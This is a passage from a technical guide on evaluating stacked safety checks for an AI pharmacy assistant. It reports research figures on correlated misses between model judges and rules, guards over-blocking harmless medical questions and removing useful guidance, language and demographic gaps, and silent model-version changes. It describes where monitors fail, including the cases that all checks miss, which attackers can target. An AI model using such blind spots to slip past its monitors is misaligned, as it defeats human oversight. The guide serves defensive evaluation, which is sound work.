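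The errors of real checks fall somewhere between fully independent and fully overlapping. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that seven safeguards together refused 60% of harmless requests, compared with 81% if their errors had been independent and 39% for the strictest one alone. The extra false positives can outweigh the benefit of combining checks. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors for AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one of its components. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combination's flags would be correct, compared with 57% for the single detector.

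Overlap has the opposite effect on misses. Two checks that each miss 10% of bad outputs miss only 1% together if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation φ, they miss

0.1<sup>2</sup> + φ × 0.1 × 0.9

With a correlation of 0.4, that comes to 4.6%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 560 actions that an AI agent should not take, such as deleting a production database:

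| Combination | Misses of each check | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges in the first row were Claude models, but pairing judges from different companies helped little. Adding pattern rules helped more because their errors were mostly unrelated to the judges' errors. But the rules are not sufficient. Their developers had tuned or patched them using most of the test cases, and on a separate set about cloud services and other unfamiliar systems, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions.

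Improving one check may also add nothing to what the checks catch together. A package of extra rules reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the judges were already catching every additional dangerous action it caught.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one text follows from another, which is close to what a groundedness check does. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

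k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The test deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so accuracy would probably be higher for leaflets. The models' errors may still overlap as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

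The pharmacy should therefore combine checks that work in different ways, such as the dose arithmetic and a model that reads the leaflet. It should also run every check on the same set of known bad outputs and count the outputs that all the checks miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

### Blocking legitimate questions

A guard that reacts to alarming words will block many ordinary medical questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four guards on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and 1,100 dangerous requests. Llama Guard 3 (1B), ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian blocked 7.4%, 5.3% and 3.8% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 0.2%, but it caught only 46% of the dangerous requests, while the other three caught about 95% or more. The harmless questions came from medical exams, and a pharmacy's customers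 would word theirs differently.

The results also show that bare refusals can remove useful guidance. Without a guard, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the dangerous requests, and its score for safe, useful guidance was 96 out of 100. Adding Llama Guard 3 reduced the unsafe answers to 0.1%, but the score for useful guidance fell to 1. The model already handled most of these requests well, for example by sending people to a doctor, and the guard replaced those answers with bare refusals.

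Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts that contain frightening words, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard 20%, and the team's own guard 12%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%.

At a pharmacy, the customers most likely to trigger such a guard may be those who most need an answer. For example, a parent whose child has swallowed tablets has to mention an overdose. In an emergency like this, a wrong block could do as much harm as a miss, which would raise the threshold from 2% to 50%. The pharmacy should set a separate threshold for emergencies and keep a test set of legitimate questions about overdose, pregnancy, addiction and end-of-life care. It also needs to let customers report a block, because they can't see the answer that was withheld.

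### Languages, groups and subjects

A good overall score can hide a language in which the check barely works. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guards on policies and conversations in English and ten African languages:

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
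| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1% | 81.5% | 52.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 82.1% | 67.8% | 75.4% |

The figures are F1 scores. Translating the policy lowered the scores of both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard but raised DynaGuard's, so a team has to test the effect on its own guard. Some of the drop may come from the translations, since the researchers used Google Translate and native speakers checked only samples in four languages.

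Subjects differed less. Averaged over the models, the error rate in English was 6.5% for politics and government and 5.7% for health.

A change in F1 also doesn't show which kind of error has increased. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports missed harm and wrongful flags separately for each language. The pharmacy should do the same, since customers who write in Polish might face more blocks, more dangerous answers or both. It will need a separate sample for each language. If only 2% of the 3,000 passed outputs that staff read were in Polish, finding no bad ones among those 60 would give an upper bound of about 5% on the share of passed Polish outputs that are bad.

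Errors can also depend on whom a text is about. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) measured how well models detect bias against different groups. For Llama Guard 3, the disparity between groups was 0.51 in the miss rate but only 0.05 in the false positive rate, so comparing only false positive rates would have made the model look fair.

A simple test is to change only the group named in a sentence. *When to Invoke* (2026) gives an example in which this changes a toxicity score from 0.88 to 0.69 or 0.78. With a threshold of 0.75, the check would flag the sentence for two groups and pass it for the third. The pharmacy can vary the nationality or religion of the person in a question the same way. It shouldn't expect equal scores when it varies age or pregnancy, because those can change which advice is safe.

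### Retesting after a change

A threshold suits one version of a check. Yang ran the same actions past two versions of Claude Sonnet:

| Version | Dangerous actions missed (of 560) | Acceptable actions flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 76 |
| Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |

A team that upgraded its judge without retesting would have had far fewer complaints about wrong blocks and more than four times as many misses. The model can also change without the team's knowledge. When Yang requested the latest Claude Opus, the provider served an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field that records which model handled the call. The pharmacy should log the model version recorded in that field and, where the provider allows it, request an exact version.

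Changing the assistant's model can also affect calibration, even if the check stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%, depending on which model had written the answers. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a similar problem with a guard that refers uncertain cases to a person. Without a calibration step in training, its confidence scores didn't carry over to new settings, and it would have referred most cases.

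After any change to the assistant, a check or the policy, the pharmacy can do three things before relying on its old threshold:

1. Rerun a fixed set of labelled outputs, after relabelling any that a policy change affects.
2. Run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic for a few days, and have staff read the outputs on which they disagree.
3. Draw a new sample of passed outputs, because a new assistant may make errors that the fixed set doesn't contain.

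### People who try to evade a check

All these measurements describe ordinary traffic or fixed test sets. People who try to get past a check succeed more often than its benchmark scores suggest because, unlike a fixed test set, they can adapt. Yang warns that the low overlap between rules and judges shouldn't reassure anyone facing an attacker who targets the cases that both miss. Averages can also hide weak spots. Tehabsim and colleagues found detectors that had high overall scores but caught few attacks of particular types at a strict threshold.

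The pharmacy should therefore have authorised specialists test how well its checks resist attack and report those results separately from the everyday miss rate. The database permissions recommended earlier still apply if every check fails.
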